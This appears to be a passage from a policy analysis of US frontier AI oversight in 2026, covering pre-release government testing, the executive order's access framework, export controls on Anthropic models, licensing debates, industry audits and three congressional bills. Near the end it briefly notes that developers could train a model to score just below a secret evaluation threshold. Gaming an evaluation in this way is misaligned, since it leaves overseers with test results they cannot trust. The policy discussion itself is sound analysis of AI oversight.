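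The center has fewer than 200 staff and no power to demand information or stop a release. A company that suspects its model is dangerous can legally decline the test and release the model anyway. The original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some findings still become public, such as the center's observation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

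### Access before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On June 2 the White House responded with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

Trump's AI executive order provided for a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order had proposed 90 days, according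 to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The government must protect the developer's secrets.

The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although many summaries describe it as a wait before public release. If the partners received the model on September 1 and the public on October 1, the government could have had it since August 2, about 60 days before the public.

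The longest period in the American order is 30 days, or about 21 working days, and the order sets no minimum. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most risk tests, so the order's maximum is close to the Code's suggested minimum. The order also bases the "covered" label on hacking ability alone, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at biology could fall outside the framework, though the Commerce Department's center might still test it.

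The Congressional Research Service adds that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers don't take part or the review is too short. Developers that do take part may have to answer more probing questions about their training data and their own red-teaming results.

### Export controls and the argument about licensing

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, but the public lost access altogether until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5.

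On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that these events amount to a "de facto" licensing system. He made the case in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and later more briefly in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare (Conner 2026). He concedes that no single step creates such a system, but says that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early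 and when the public gets it. In his view, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models also served as an implicit threat to every other developer.

A voluntary test can be hard to refuse if refusing makes a delayed release more likely. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day, and its developer sees a one in five chance that a government test will lead to a 30-day delay. Submitting the model then costs an average of $30 million in lost earnings. If refusing the test would raise the chance of that delay to one in two, refusing costs an average of $75 million, so the developer submits. Without the threat of delay, refusing would cost nothing, and a developer with a worrying model would have a strong reason to keep it from the testers.

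The administration can reply that its order expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and that OpenAI agreed to a request. A contributor to Just Security argued that a compulsory system would need authority from Congress and that courts would quickly stop one without it. This may help explain why the system is informal. If the government makes a request and backs it with a separate power, such as export controls, it never has to defend the request in court as a licensing rule.

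Some people who disagree with Conner about much else share his description of the system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the programme an involuntary preapproval regime in June. Not all the critics object to the government having the power to block models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which called the existing arrangement arbitrary, reports that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

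They worry about favouritism. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought that taking down Anthropic had become a priority. Conner imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but argues that outsiders couldn't tell if it did.

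### The unpublished framework

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on August 1, 2026, but it has not published it. On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information.

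This secrecy also causes practical problems. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so the engineers who prepare a model for review might not be allowed to know how the review works. The American system keeps both the results and the rules secret, while the EU keeps its Model Reports confidential but publishes the Code that sets out what they must contain.

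The administration has since turned to private auditors. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the auditor's reports. The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

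In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they set no date for the auditors to finish. As in Illinois, the company chooses and pays the auditor, but Illinois can enforce its requirement.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals on frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), except for the information on model cards, which comes from a summary of the original FRONTIER bill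 in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations under a licensing system | Evaluations against government standards, before internal or external deployment |
| Who runs them | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
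| What developers publish | Model cards, in the July version | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Power to block release | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block unacceptably dangerous models |

The MONITOR Act most closely resembles American drug law, but its licence for release would not cover a model that the developer does not release. The SAFE AI Act would cover such models by having government staff test models before internal use as well. It would also let the Commerce Department's center limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, and require a set level of human oversight.

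The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months later. OpenAI took only 17 months to go from o3, which it rated below High for hacking, to GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the original FRONTIER bill was meant to prevent a patchwork of them. A developer could therefore face federal tests and still have to publish a report in California. That combination might work better than either law alone, because the federal tests would produce results even if the developer chose not to run its own, and California would require the developer to summarise what it knew.

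Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had wanted a stronger law in New York, proposed a narrower duty in October. Companies would have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in that work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A regulator could hardly enforce the SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of development without this information. The proposal should also do little to discourage testing, since a company can measure how much of its code or research a model produced without testing the model for dangers.

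### Confidential tests and published results

Confidential tests have advantages. If the questions stay secret, developers cannot train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, so a high score is more likely to reflect real ability. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no company has. They can also record exactly which request produced a working attack, which would be reckless to publish.

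Secrecy may also make developers more willing to have their models tested, as it may with the EU's confidential reports. But this advantage shrinks if officials respond to bad results with sudden bans. After June 2026, a developer had to fear an unpredictable regulator instead of disappointed customers, and it could not tell from the rules which results would lead officials to act.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the testers in the way critics checked OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. If a small federal team chose a poor test of autonomy, or ran a good one for too few hours, outsiders would not have the information to criticise it. They also could not tell whether the government had tested the version on sale, a problem the UK's AI Security Institute had with GPT-5.5. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems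 makes those systems a target for attackers.

Outsiders can read published reports but, as Reuel and colleagues found, seldom have a second result to compare them with. The government could provide some of these second results if it released even brief results from its own evaluations.

Most of what outsiders need can be published safely. For each model, the government could state which version it tested and for how long, whether the safeguards were on, which risks it examined and whether the model crossed the threshold. It could keep the test questions and successful attacks secret. Anthropic has already announced what Mythos could do, and OpenAI has published its Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which weakens any objection from officials that announcing a model's hacking ability would attract thieves.

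The case for keeping the threshold secret is stronger, because a developer that knew it might train a model to score just below it. That reason does not apply to the names of the participating companies or the legal basis for the reviews.

A second confidential tester could check the first one's work without any publication. The UK's institute already examines some American models before release. But Conner says the unpublished framework leaves open whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments.
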